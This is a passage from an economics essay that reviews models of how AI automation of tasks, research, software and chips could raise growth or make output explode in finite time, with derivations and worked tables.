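If A grows at 1 percent and capital at 3 percent, output grows at 2.5 percent when machines do half of the tasks and at 3.4 percent when they do four fifths. Faster growth then speeds up capital accumulation, which raises growth again. In the simulation, this acceleration lasts for 150 years with no change in the capital share, so a steady labour share does not guarantee steady growth.

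Aghion and colleagues come closest to matching recent American experience when their model alternates 30-year bursts of automation with 30-year pauses. At some dates, this produces a high capital share and slow growth together. But they chose the pattern to resemble the data, so the resemblance is weak evidence that automation comes in bursts.

### What infinite productivity is worth

Jones and Tonetti take the weak-link argument to its extreme by asking how much richer a country would become if machines did some fixed set of tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed.

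Divide all tasks into a set that becomes infinitely productive and a set that stays as it is. Write their combined outputs as Y₁ and Y₀ and their weights as a₁ and a₀:

Y^ρ = a₁Y₁^ρ + a₀Y₀^ρ

In a competitive economy each term, divided by Y^ρ, is that set's share of GDP. Call the share of the tasks to be automated m. The other tasks then account for 1 − m, so a₀Y₀^ρ = (1 − m)Y^ρ. As Y₁ goes to infinity, Y₁^ρ goes to zero, because ρ is negative. What remains is

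(new Y)^ρ = (1 − m)Y^ρ

new Y / old Y = (1/(1 − m))^(σ/(1−σ))

When m is small the gain is roughly m·σ/(1 − σ). At σ = ½ it is simply m.

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. Labour receives about two thirds. Jones and Tonetti use half of all labour as a stand-in for cognitive work, so that share is about one third of GDP. The table gives output after the change as a multiple of output before it.

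| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (m = 2%) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all labour (m = 33%) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything (m = 95%) | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that an infinite amount of software would make the country only 2 percent richer. That figure assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is ½. At 0.3, the value he and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1 percent. If the tasks done by half of all labour could instead be performed in unlimited amounts, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 19 percent by their formula, though their March 2026 draft gives 18.

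They chose 0.3 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They regard those estimates as upper limits on σ because firms can respond to cheaper capital by automating more tasks, which raises the measured elasticity above the elasticity between tasks. Automating half of all labour raises output by a fifth if σ is 0.3 and more than triples it if σ is 0.75. If σ were 1, even automating software would produce an infinite gain.

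Holding everything else constant also means that, in the calculation for half of all labour, the workers whose tasks are automated do nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, those tasks would have twice as many workers. The gain at σ = 0.3 would then be 48 percent instead of 19, and at σ = ½ output would double. Retraining half the workforce would take years, and some of these people might never be good nurses or electricians, so the true gain is probably between what it would be if none of them moved and if all of them did. Investment would raise it further over a longer period. Even so, infinite productivity in the automated tasks would produce only a finite, one-time gain.

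Long-run growth depends on the last tasks to be automated. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia during the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If people always do 5 percent of the tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at them. If machines take over every task by some date, production follows an AK model with improving machines, and growth accelerates without limit. If the share of tasks people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, either outcome is possible.

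Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti treat the weak links too passively. In their model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, but firms would have a strong incentive to aim research at the weak links. He also suggests that AI may become a kind of digital worker that investment can multiply, and that people and machines may do the weak-link tasks together, so that better machines make the people more productive.

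The incentive Coey describes is real, and the model implies it, since most of the income goes to the weak links. But in the model, a digital worker that can do a human task is a machine that has automated that task. This part of his objection is therefore about how long the weak links will last, and it doesn't change the formula. Joint production is a deeper challenge, because it would let abundant capital raise the output of tasks that still need people. Coey acknowledges that he hasn't worked these suggestions into a model, so his essay doesn't show how much faster growth would be.

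### When automation outruns capital

The weak-link models assume that labour is scarcer than capital, in the sense that each human task gets less labour than each automated task gets capital. Automation raises output only when this holds, because the gain comes from replacing a scarce input with a plentiful one. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, studied what happens when it stops holding. Automation spreads capital over more tasks and concentrates labour on fewer, so for a given capital stock there is a point at which

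K/f = L/(1 − f), or f = K/(K + L)

The next table returns to the economy with one worker, nine units of capital and σ = ½.

| Share of tasks that machines do | Capital per automated task | Labour per human task | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.24 | 90% |
| 75% | 12 | 4 | 8.0 | 4.00 | 50% |
| 85% | 10.6 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 2.13 | 22% |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 10% |
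| 95% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 10% |

At 90 percent the two inputs are equally scarce. If engineers automate still more tasks, firms have too few machines to use the new methods everywhere, so they leave some people in jobs that machines could do. One more worker then adds exactly as much as one more machine. The production function becomes

Y = A(K + L)

Once automation passes a threshold, machines and people are perfect substitutes at the margin, even if 5 or 10 percent of tasks still need a person. An economy with as much capital as labour reaches the threshold when machines do half of the tasks, and one with ten times as much capital as labour reaches it at 91 percent. The threshold doesn't depend on σ, which measures how strongly the tasks complement each other.

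The wage in the table rises at first, because automation makes the whole economy more productive, and then falls by three quarters as the share of tasks done by machines goes from 75 to 90 percent. In Korinek and Suh's example, with ten units of capital per worker and σ = 0.2, it falls by about 85 percent, starting when machines do 83 percent of the tasks. A worker or a government that extrapolated from the rise would not foresee the fall.

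Something similar may happen within an occupation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are now more of them and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of their job can make the rest more valuable. If machines could do every part of a job, as Jones expects of driving for Uber, wages in that job would fall.

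While Y = A(K + L) holds, returns to capital stop diminishing, so investment can drive growth as in an AK model. But capital accumulation also ends this phase. If machines can do 95 percent of the tasks in the example, the phase ends once the worker has 19 units of capital. Labour then becomes scarce again, returns to capital diminish, and output approaches its ceiling of 400. Incomplete automation can therefore produce a period of growth driven by capital alone, possibly a long one, but not endless growth.

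Korinek and Suh simulate such an episode, in which AI quickly automates a large share of work and leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, recover once enough capital has accumulated, and then rise with output. They recover only if capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation. In the earlier example with a saving rate of 21 percent, capital grows by about 16 percent a year when output comes almost entirely from machines. If machines could take over more than 16 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the wage would stay at its floor. If machines can do every task, Korinek and Suh show that the wage falls to that floor no matter how much people save.

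### New tasks

The models so far hold the list of tasks fixed, but the economy keeps creating new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, argue that this can renew the demand for labour indefinitely. In their model, researchers can either automate existing tasks or invent new ones in which people have an advantage. Automation reduces the cost of producing with labour, which makes further automation less profitable and inventing new tasks more profitable. The economy therefore returns to a path on which the two kinds of innovation proceed at the same rate, and the automated share of tasks, the growth rate and labour's share of income stay constant.

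This stabilizing mechanism, which works through prices, is a good explanation of why two centuries of automation haven't made labour redundant. But Acemoglu and Restrepo also show that it can fail. If the cost of using capital is low enough relative to wages in the long run, the economy ends up automating every task.

A more basic reply is that people have had an advantage in new tasks only because machines lacked some human ability, so a machine that could do everything a person can do could also do the new tasks. Korinek and Suh support this by breaking jobs into much smaller pieces. Writing instructions for AI systems is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding on a goal, drafting a text, reading the result, judging it and trying again, all of which people did long before. If innovation only recombines elementary abilities, machines that have those abilities could do a new job without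 anyone having to automate it first.

The reply applies only once machines can do everything at a reasonable cost, so it doesn't show that new tasks will stop helping workers before then. It also doesn't cover work that people choose to reserve for other people. Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, and find that if society keeps enough such jobs for humans, labour can stay scarce and wages can keep rising even when full automation is technically possible.

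New tasks also don't necessarily raise output. Jones and Tonetti note that when tasks are gross complements, each additional essential task is another weak link and can make the economy poorer. They prefer to treat most innovation as a new way of doing an old task. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In their model, automation can therefore eventually take over every task people do. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model this may never happen, in which case the remaining human tasks both protect the labour share and stop capital from driving growth alone.

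## When automated research makes output infinite in finite time

So far, we have assumed that technology improves at a pace that does not depend on the size of the economy. If machines also do research, a richer economy can afford more research, and the resulting discoveries make it richer still. This feedback can raise ε above zero and make output infinite at a finite date.

The idea began outside economics. The statistician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, notes that Good did not turn this into an explicit model. His argument does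 not specify how long each step takes. If every improvement is harder to find than the last, the machines could keep improving forever, but more and more slowly.

The computer scientist Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supplied equations twenty years later. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with the human community at the start as 1. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys:

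dc/dt = R·x

growth rate of x = 0.173·c

Computing power per dollar doubles every four years when c is 1, which was Solomonoff's estimate of the pace at the time, and every two years when c is 2. At R = 1, a year's budget would buy as much research capacity, at the starting price, as all human computer scientists have. The community then becomes infinite in a little under 5 years. This takes about 11 years at R = 0.1 and a little over 21 at R = 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much delays the explosion by only about 17 years because the explosion comes mostly from falling prices.

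Solomonoff wrote that infinite results usually mean the equations break down near that point, and he expected instead a scientific community at least a hundred times as large. His equations also leave out any increase in the difficulty of research, so a community of a given size doubles computing power per dollar as quickly after the thousandth improvement as after the first. Growth economists have since asked whether output would still become infinite in finite time if ideas get harder to find.

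### Why ideas differ from machines

Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Every bakery can use the same recipe, for example, though each needs its own oven. In the production function Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), doubling capital and labour doubles output, because a second set of bakeries can copy the first. Doubling the technology level A as well quadruples output. Aghion and colleagues trace these increasing returns to the economist Paul Romer's 1990 work.

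Increasing returns do not cause an explosion as long as people are essential, because higher output leads to more machines but not to more people, at least in today's rich countries. If machines can replace people in research, more output leads to more capital, which leads to more research, better technology and then still more output.

With the amount of human labour fixed and its contribution absorbed into the constants, three equations describe the loop:

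Y = A·K^α

dK/dt = sY − δK

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·K^ξ

The third is the idea production function, which gives the speed of discovery. The research exponent on capital, ξ, measures how much additional capital speeds up research. If ξ is ½, four times as much capital doubles the speed. The difficulty parameter, β, measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing by A shows the two forces at work on the growth rate of technology:

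growth of A = c·K^ξ/A^β

Capital raises this growth rate and past success lowers it. To see which force wins, suppose that capital stays in proportion to output, as it does in steady growth. Then K is proportional to A·K^α, which means that K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the last equation gives

growth of A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Growth accelerates towards a finite date if

ξ/(1−α) > β

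With α = ½ and both ξ and β equal to 1, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises capital by 2 percent, because the extra output is invested in machines that produce still more output. The added capital makes research 2 percent faster, while ideas have become 1 percent harder to find. Technology therefore grows about 1 percent faster, and the next round starts from this higher growth rate. Growth would be steady if the two sides of the condition were equal, and would slow down without ever stopping if the left side were smaller.

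### The proof and its correction

This derivation is incomplete because capital does not stay in proportion to output when growth speeds up. Output rises faster than investment can add capital, and in an explosion capital falls ever further behind. A proof has to show that the feedback between capital and output is still fast enough to make output infinite in finite time.

Aghion and colleagues published a proof of the condition in 2019. They multiplied the growth rate of capital by that of technology and tried to show that the product exceeds a rising power of A. The economist Philip Trammell found that the last step was wrong and gave a correct proof of the same condition. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, suspected that a shorter proof existed and gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025. He published its answer in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026)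 and wrote that he wished he had come up with it himself in 2017.

The trick is to measure technology and capital on different scales. Let a = A^β and k = K^(1−α). By the chain rule,

da/dt = β·A^(β−1)·dA/dt = βc·K^ξ

dk/dt = (1−α)·K^(−α)·dK/dt = (1−α)sA − (1−α)δk

The powers that represented diminishing returns, A^(1−β) in research and K^α in production, have cancelled. Leaving wear aside for a moment and writing everything in terms of a and k gives two linked power equations:

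da/dt = c₁·k^q, where q = ξ/(1−α)

dk/dt = c₂·a^p, where p = 1/β

Each variable now drives only the other. Dividing the first equation by the second gives c₂·a^p da = c₁·k^q dk. Integrating both sides shows that a^(p+1) eventually becomes proportional to k^(q+1). Substituting for k in the first equation leaves

da/dt ∝ a^(q(p+1)/(q+1))

This has the form dx/dt = c·x^(1+ε), which explodes when the exponent is above 1. That requires q(p+1) > q+1, which simplifies to pq > 1. Since pq = ξ/[β(1−α)], this is the condition derived above. The product pq is called the loop gain because it measures whether one trip round the loop strengthens or weakens an initial improvement.

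Depreciation does not change the condition. It subtracts an amount proportional to k from dk/dt, but when pq exceeds 1, the term in a^p outgrows k and depreciation becomes negligible. A country that starts with more capital than it can maintain will lose some of it at first, but ideas don't wear out, so technology keeps improving and investment eventually exceeds depreciation.

The explosion is slower in the proof than under the shortcut. The shortcut gives ε = q − β. Accounting for capital's lag, as the proof does, gives ε = (q − β)/(q + 1), which is always below 1. In the example with α = ½ and ξ = β = 1, ε falls from 1 to ⅓. If technology starts out growing at 2 percent a year, the explosion comes after 50 years under the shortcut and after 150 years under the full equations if capital doesn't wear out. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the full equations give a little over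 100 years, because capital nearly keeps pace with output while growth is slow.

### Automating research alone

Suppose machines do all research but production still depends on people, so that output is proportional to A·L and capital rises only as fast as technology. The exponent ξ then equals λ, which measures how well simultaneous research efforts add up. It is below 1 if laboratories often make the same discovery. Trammell and Korinek show that output becomes infinite in finite time only if λ is greater than β, which means that the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1.

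For the American economy as a whole, r is estimated at about one third. With λ = 1 and β = 3, growth fades even with automated research. If growth began at 2 percent a year, technology would take 75 years to double and another 300 to double again. With a fixed number of human researchers, the first doubling would take 117 years and the second more than 900. If the population grows, automated research raises long-run growth modestly, from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

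The transition could still be fast. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The world employs about that many human researchers, and the stock of chips has been doubling every ten months. Research effort could therefore multiply for years before a shortage of people to build the chips slowed it. In that time, automated researchers might also work out how to automate production.

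Some fields may also have much higher returns to research than the economy as a whole. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research alone, with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. AI can improve in two ways. Greater efficiency lets each chip do more research work, and greater capability lets AI perform a larger share of research tasks. Suppose that each 1 percent of technical progress raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. With an elasticity of substitution σ between tasks that is below 1, progress explodes if

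λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit research, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. An explosion is possible in this model even though machines never do every task, because the share left to people can shrink fast enough that it stops limiting research.

Tadepalli divides each left-hand side by the right-hand side, so an explosion requires both ratios to exceed 1. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, but the range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations. The efficiency ratio is the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, and existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the chips that laboratories need to run experiments and train new systems,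 so the 49 percent does not account for a chip shortage. The explosion is in AI technology, which is only one of the technologies that determine national output.

### Automating production as well

When production is fully automated (α = 1), output is technology times capital, Y = AK. If research used no capital, a fixed number of human researchers would improve technology more and more slowly. The growth rate of output would still rise without limit (unbounded acceleration), because each improvement permanently raises the rate at which machines can produce more machines.

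If research uses any capital, ξ/(1−α) rises without limit as α approaches 1, so it exceeds β however small ξ is and however hard ideas are to find. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating both production and research causes a finite-time explosion for any value of β. The same holds if machines do all of production but only a tenth of research.

| What machines do | When output becomes infinite at a finite date |
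|---|---|
| All research, while output still depends on people | Only if λ > β |
| All production, with research by people without capital | Never, but growth accelerates without limit |
| All of both | Always |
| Part of both | If ξ/(1−α) > β |

Even when the model always produces an explosion, it can take centuries to arrive. Suppose an AK economy saves 25 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital each year and starts with A = 0.4. Suppose also that β is 3.1, machines contribute a tenth of research, and technology initially grows by 1 percent a year. The explosion is then more than 300 years away. But capital is growing by about 20 percent a year after 180 years, so this economy would be transformed long before its equations fail.

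### How much partial automation is enough

The fourth case in the table is the closest to the present, since machines already do part of the work in both production and research. In Zeira's model of automation, the exponent on capital is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by cost. The exponent on capital in research can be read the same way if λ is 1. Suppose that labour receives 60 percent of income in production, so α is 0.4, and that capital accounts for 10 percent of research, so ξ is 0.1. Let β be 3.1, which is consistent with the estimate that r is about one third.

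Today's economy is far below the threshold. A 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises capital by 1.7 percent, which makes research only 0.17 percent faster. The same improvement makes ideas 3.1 percent harder to find, so the loop gain is 0.17/3.1, or about 0.05.

If machines did all research, ξ would be 1 and the condition would become 1/(1−α) > 3.1, so labour's share of production would have to fall below 0.32. Starting from 0.6, this means automating about 46 percent of the production tasks that people now do. Alternatively, suppose that machines take over the same fraction x of human tasks in both activities. Then the condition is

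1 − 0.9(1 − x) > 3.1 × 0.6(1 − x)

which holds once x exceeds about 64 percent.

| Human production tasks automated | Human research tasks automated | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.05 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.54 |
| 46% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.59 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 90% | 4.9 |
| 95% | 0% | 1.1 |

These thresholds are sensitive to β. Trammell and Korinek cite Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that average research ability has fallen as a larger share of the population has gone into research. Copies of the most capable AI system would not show this decline. Without it, Ekerdt and Wu put r at about three fifths, which makes β about 1.67. Automating all research would then bring the economy exactly to the threshold with no further automation of production, and equal automation of both would reach it at 47 percent instead of 64. The thresholds are less sensitive to the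 labour share. At 52.8 percent, the latest American figure, they are 39 and 61 percent with β = 3.1.

All of these percentages are based on an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly 1. If it is below 1, as in the weak-link models, automating 64 percent of tasks and then stopping would not produce an explosion, because the tasks left to people would limit output.

Steady automation of research can still sustain exponential growth in a weak-link economy with a fixed number of researchers, who could not sustain it without automation. Aghion and colleagues assume that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, so the researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With an elasticity of ½, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 2 percent a year. If β is 3.1, technology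 then grows by about 0.65 percent a year.

### Would ideas run out?

The most familiar objection to an explosion is that researchers find the easy ideas first. AI research has already made some of its easy gains. Tadepalli's example is removing duplicated text from training data, which a laboratory can discover only once. The condition uses β to account for ideas becoming harder to find, but β may differ between machines and people.

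Aghion and colleagues separate two reasons why discovery gets harder. One is the burden of knowledge: each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can add anything. An AI system that can absorb far more of what is already known might escape this burden. The other is that researchers may be using up a limited stock of ideas, which better researchers could not replenish. Trammell and Korinek add that human brains can consider only a few ideas in combination. If this limit is part of the difficulty, large AI systems might face a lower β. These are reasons to expect some fall in β, but nobody knows how much of its current value comes from researchers' limitations and how much from the shrinking stock of ideas.

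If the supply of ideas is finite, β must eventually rise without limit and technology must stop improving. That rules out infinite output, but a great deal of growth could still come first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes a calculation in which research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after AI matches the human contribution. Even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the historical rate, technology improves about 50-fold, an improvement that would take more than 300 years at the present pace.

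Most of that gain comes from assuming that effort grows by a factor of almost 10 million over the decade. If effort then stopped growing, the same formula with λ = 1 would multiply technology by only about 2.4 in the following decade. Fishing out is therefore a strong objection to a self-reinforcing explosion, but only a weak objection to a single decade of very rapid progress driven by a huge increase in the number of researchers.

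### Can research happen all at once?

A second objection concerns λ. If a medical trial has to follow patients for five years, a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers still has to wait five years. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which the growth rate of technology rises with research effort but can never exceed some ceiling, so automating research can raise growth only as far as that ceiling.

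The historical record does not show whether such a ceiling exists. The number of researchers has risen enormously over the past century while growth has stayed about the same. Perhaps ideas became harder to find just as fast as research effort grew, or perhaps ideas are no harder to find and additional researchers contribute almost nothing because they work in parallel. An estimate of r can't distinguish between these explanations because it gives only the ratio of λ to β. But millions of artificial researchers would bring a surge of discoveries under the first explanation and make hardly any difference under the second.

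One reply is that machines need not work in parallel the way people do. In an afterthought to his 1985 essay, Solomonoff wrote that two experts are worth more inside one head than in one room. Scientists exchange their thoughts slowly, through speech and writing, while the parts of one large machine could share all their information. Making a machine n times larger might therefore raise its scientific output more than n times. Trammell and Korinek also suggest that better technology could raise the ceiling, for example by making each step of a calculation faster. Growth could then accelerate without limit, but only if the ceiling rises fast enough as technology improves, which they regard as speculative for now.

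Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the generation time of the feedback loop, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. If the generation time has a fixed minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, so capability is finite at every date, however large the improvement in each round. A finite-time explosion requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

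The standard equations assume that every discovery speeds up research immediately. In the earlier example with ε = 1 and initial growth of 2 percent, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the sixth takes about nine months. If chip factories or experiments need at least a year for each round, the equations stop being a good description after about 48 years, when technology is 32 times its initial level. Growth would by then exceed 60 percent a year, but it would no longer become infinite at year 50.

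Ord also shows that the choice of a power law matters more than it seems to. For any equation dA/dt = f(A) with f always positive, the time needed to reach infinity is

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

and an explosion requires this to be finite. With f(A) = A^(1+ε), it is finite for every positive ε, so growth that keeps accelerating always explodes. With f(A) = A·log A, it is infinite. Each doubling of A then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it, and the result is unbounded acceleration. Kendiukhov had found the same for an AI whose growth rate depends on the logarithm of its own intelligence.

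This case can arise from a formula that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers, in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to the logarithm of research effort, with no fishing out. If research effort rises in proportion to technology, the formula becomes A·log A. This curve would be hard to distinguish from a power law with a small ε using past data, so a model's singularity may come from its author's choice of a convenient formula. Growth would become extremely fast on either curve, and Ord himself thinks that a model with an explosion can describe part of the path well.

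### Would anyone pay for the research?

The last objection concerns incentives. A firm that invents a better product earns profits only until someone else invents a better one still, a process that economists call creative destruction. If the interest rate is i and competitors replace a product with probability h each year, an innovation that earns a profit of π a year is worth

V = π/(i + h)

Suppose π is $1 million and i is 5 percent. An innovation that lasts 20 years on average (h = 0.05) is worth $10 million. One that lasts two years is worth $1.8 million, and one that lasts a month is worth about $83,000. As discoveries speed up, the reward for each one shrinks towards zero. Trammell and Korinek point out that many growth models of this kind already treat capital as the only input to research and still produce no explosion, because firms stop investing in innovation before one can occur.

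Aghion and colleagues construct a case in which AI ends growth. Each innovation has two stages, and people have to carry out the second. When the automated stage goes faster, the next product arrives sooner, which reduces the reward for the human work. In the limit, people stop doing research and growth falls to zero.

They offer two replies themselves. If machines can also carry out the second stage, growth can explode as before. And if speeding up research costs money, firms will stop paying for it once the human work that complements it is disappearing, so the speed-up should stop before it ends growth. They concede that the second reply fails if AI makes innovation almost free.

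Research stops only if its reward falls faster than its cost. An innovation worth $83,000 is still profitable if automated researchers can produce it for $50,000. Profits per innovation could also rise as the economy grows. Governments pay for some research directly, so not all of it depends on temporary monopolies. Creative destruction could therefore keep private firms well short of the growth that technology allows, but public funding could loosen this limit, unlike a shortage of ideas.

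## Feedback between software, computer chips and the wider economy

The models of automated research discussed so far contain a single technology. AI depends on at least two, software and the chips that run it, and progress in each helps engineers improve the other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats such technologies as an innovation network, in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. It also includes the wider economy, which pays for the research and the machines. In this model, growth can explode once AI does 13 percent of human tasks, compared with about 64 percent when there is only one technology. Most of the difference comes from the returns to chip research.

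### Two technologies that improve each other

Let S be the level of software and H the level of chips, and suppose that

dS/dt = c₁·S^(1−β₁)·H^m

dH/dt = c₂·H^(1−β₂)·S^n

As before, β₁ and β₂ measure how fast ideas get harder to find. The exponents m and n measure spillovers. When chips get 1 percent better, software research speeds up by m percent, and when software gets 1 percent better, chip research speeds up by n percent. If either technology stopped improving, growth in the other would fade.

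The trick from the proof in the previous section works here too. Measuring the technologies as S^β₁ and H^β₂ leaves two equations in which each variable drives only the other, and both become infinite at a finite date if

m·n > β₁·β₂

An explosion requires the spillovers to outweigh the diminishing returns. Suppose β₁ is 1, β₂ is ½ and both spillovers are 0.8. A 1 percent improvement in chips makes software research 0.8 percent faster, which eventually makes software 0.8 percent better. That makes chip research 0.64 percent faster. Because β₂ is only ½, chips eventually improve by twice that, or 1.28 percent. Each cycle therefore ends with a larger improvement than it began with. If the spillovers were 0.6, the first 1 percent improvement in chips would lead to a further improvement of only 0.72 percent, and growth would fade. If software did not speed up chip research at all, n would be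 zero and no value of m could produce an explosion.

With many technologies there are many loops, and some run through three or four sectors before they close. Economists keep track of them with a feedback matrix, a table that shows how much the yearly progress of each technology responds to the level of every other. For the example with spillovers of 0.8 it looks like this:

| | If software is 1% better | If chips are 1% better |
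|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress in software changes by | 0 | +0.8% |
| Yearly progress in chips changes by | +0.8% | +0.5% |

Progress here means the amount added to a technology each year, so the growth rate rises only if progress increases by a larger percentage than the technology itself. Suppose software improves by 0.74 percent and chips by 1 percent. Yearly progress then rises by 0.80 percent in software and 1.09 percent in chips, about 1.09 times the improvement in each technology. That multiple is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If it exceeds 1, growth accelerates towards a finite date, however many technologies the network contains. With spillovers of 0.6, the largest eigenvalue is 0.9, which is below this threshold.

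### From the network to a threshold

This applies to the economy if we treat AI as a workforce. The supply of AI labour is then the amount of computing equipment the country owns, multiplied by the computing power each dollar of equipment provides and by the work the software gets out of each unit of that power. Investment raises the first, chip research the second and software research the third.

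Let f_Y, f_S, f_H and f_A be the shares of human tasks that AI does in production, software research, chip research and all other research. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, a 1 percent increase in AI labour has the same effect on an activity as f percent more workers. The returns to research, r, convert this extra effort into better technology. In the long run, 1 percent more AI labour therefore

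- improves software by r_S·f_S percent;
- improves chips by r_H·f_H percent;
- raises output, and with it the stock of computing equipment, by f_Y percent through production and by r_A·f_A divided by the labour share through general technology.

Dividing by the labour share accounts for the extra capital that a more productive economy accumulates. AI labour is modelled as software, chips and equipment multiplied together, so the three percentage effects add up. If they total more than 1 percent, AI labour produces enough additional AI labour to keep accelerating.

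Davidson and colleagues take r to be about 1 for software, 5 for chips and a third for the rest of the economy. With a labour share of 60 percent, the last becomes 0.53, and the condition is

f_Y + 1·f_S + 5·f_H + 0.53·f_A > 1

| Where AI does the same share f of human tasks | Loop gain | Share at which growth explodes |
|---|---|---|
| All four activities | 7.53f | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6f | 17% |
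| Chip research alone | 5f | 20% |
| Software research alone | f | About 100% |
| General research alone | 0.53f | Never |

Without software and chips, the sum is 1.53f and the threshold is 65 percent, almost the same as for a single technology. Adding software lowers the threshold to 40 percent, and then adding chips lowers it to 13 percent. The 13 percent is therefore only as reliable as the number 5 used to calculate it.

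Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, that automating a task in chip research has about ten times the impact of automating one in the production of goods. The condition in their paper implies a factor of five. Five is consistent with the column's 13 percent threshold for automation everywhere, whereas ten would put that threshold at 8 percent.

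In the same column, growth rises slowly at first and then steeply as AI takes over more tasks, and long-run growth doubles when 8 percent are automated. The simplified equations above give a similar answer. If the human workforce grows at the same steady rate in every activity, automating a share f of tasks multiplies long-run growth by (1 − f)/(1 − 7.53f). The multiple is 2 at 7 percent, 3 at 9 percent and 10 at 12 percent. Above 13.3 percent, there is no steady growth rate. An economist who could measure the automated share only to within two or three percentage points could not tell whether growth would settle at a higher rate or explode.

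With an elasticity of 1, AI that did 13 percent of human tasks would earn 13 percent of what workers earn now, or about 8 percent of national income. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, all computers together receive about 3 percent of American business income. The 13 percent threshold is low compared with full automation, but at that point AI would still earn more than twice what all computing does today.

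### How soon the explosion would come

Crossing the threshold does not determine when the explosion would happen, so Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. In each run, AI does a fixed share of the tasks from the start.

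| Tasks that AI does | Loop gain | Years until output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | About 6 |
| 20% of everything | 1.51 | About 9 |
| 15% of everything | 1.13 | About 16 |

The strongest feedback loop doesn't produce the earliest explosion. When AI does 20 percent of everything, two thirds of the loop gain comes from chips, which improve much more slowly than software. If AI instead does all software research, the loop runs mainly through software, which is already improving fastest, so each round takes less time. Davidson and colleagues also point out in their column that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to explode.

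They call the investment rates implied by their assumed starting path unrealistic, and recent trends would also require spending to grow very quickly. Computing power that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year, roughly the recent pace for AI hardware, spending has to grow 2.5-fold a year to keep up. A country that spent 1 percent of its output on AI chips would have to spend all of it five years later. Unless output had already risen sharply by then, investment would have to slow down, and so would the growth of AI labour that the six-year result starts from. I would therefore read the six years as a measure of how fast the feedback could work if funding were unlimited, not as a forecast.

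### How far the results depend on the returns

The 13 percent and six-year figures depend on different estimates. In the next table, one return changes at a time while the others stay fixed.

| Returns to research | Threshold with equal automation everywhere | Loop gain with all software research and 5% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Software 1, chips 5 (baseline) | 13% | 1.33 |
| Software 0.5 | 14% | 0.83 |
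| Software 2 | 12% | 2.33 |
| Chips 2.5 | 20% | 1.20 |
| Chips 1 | 28% | 1.13 |

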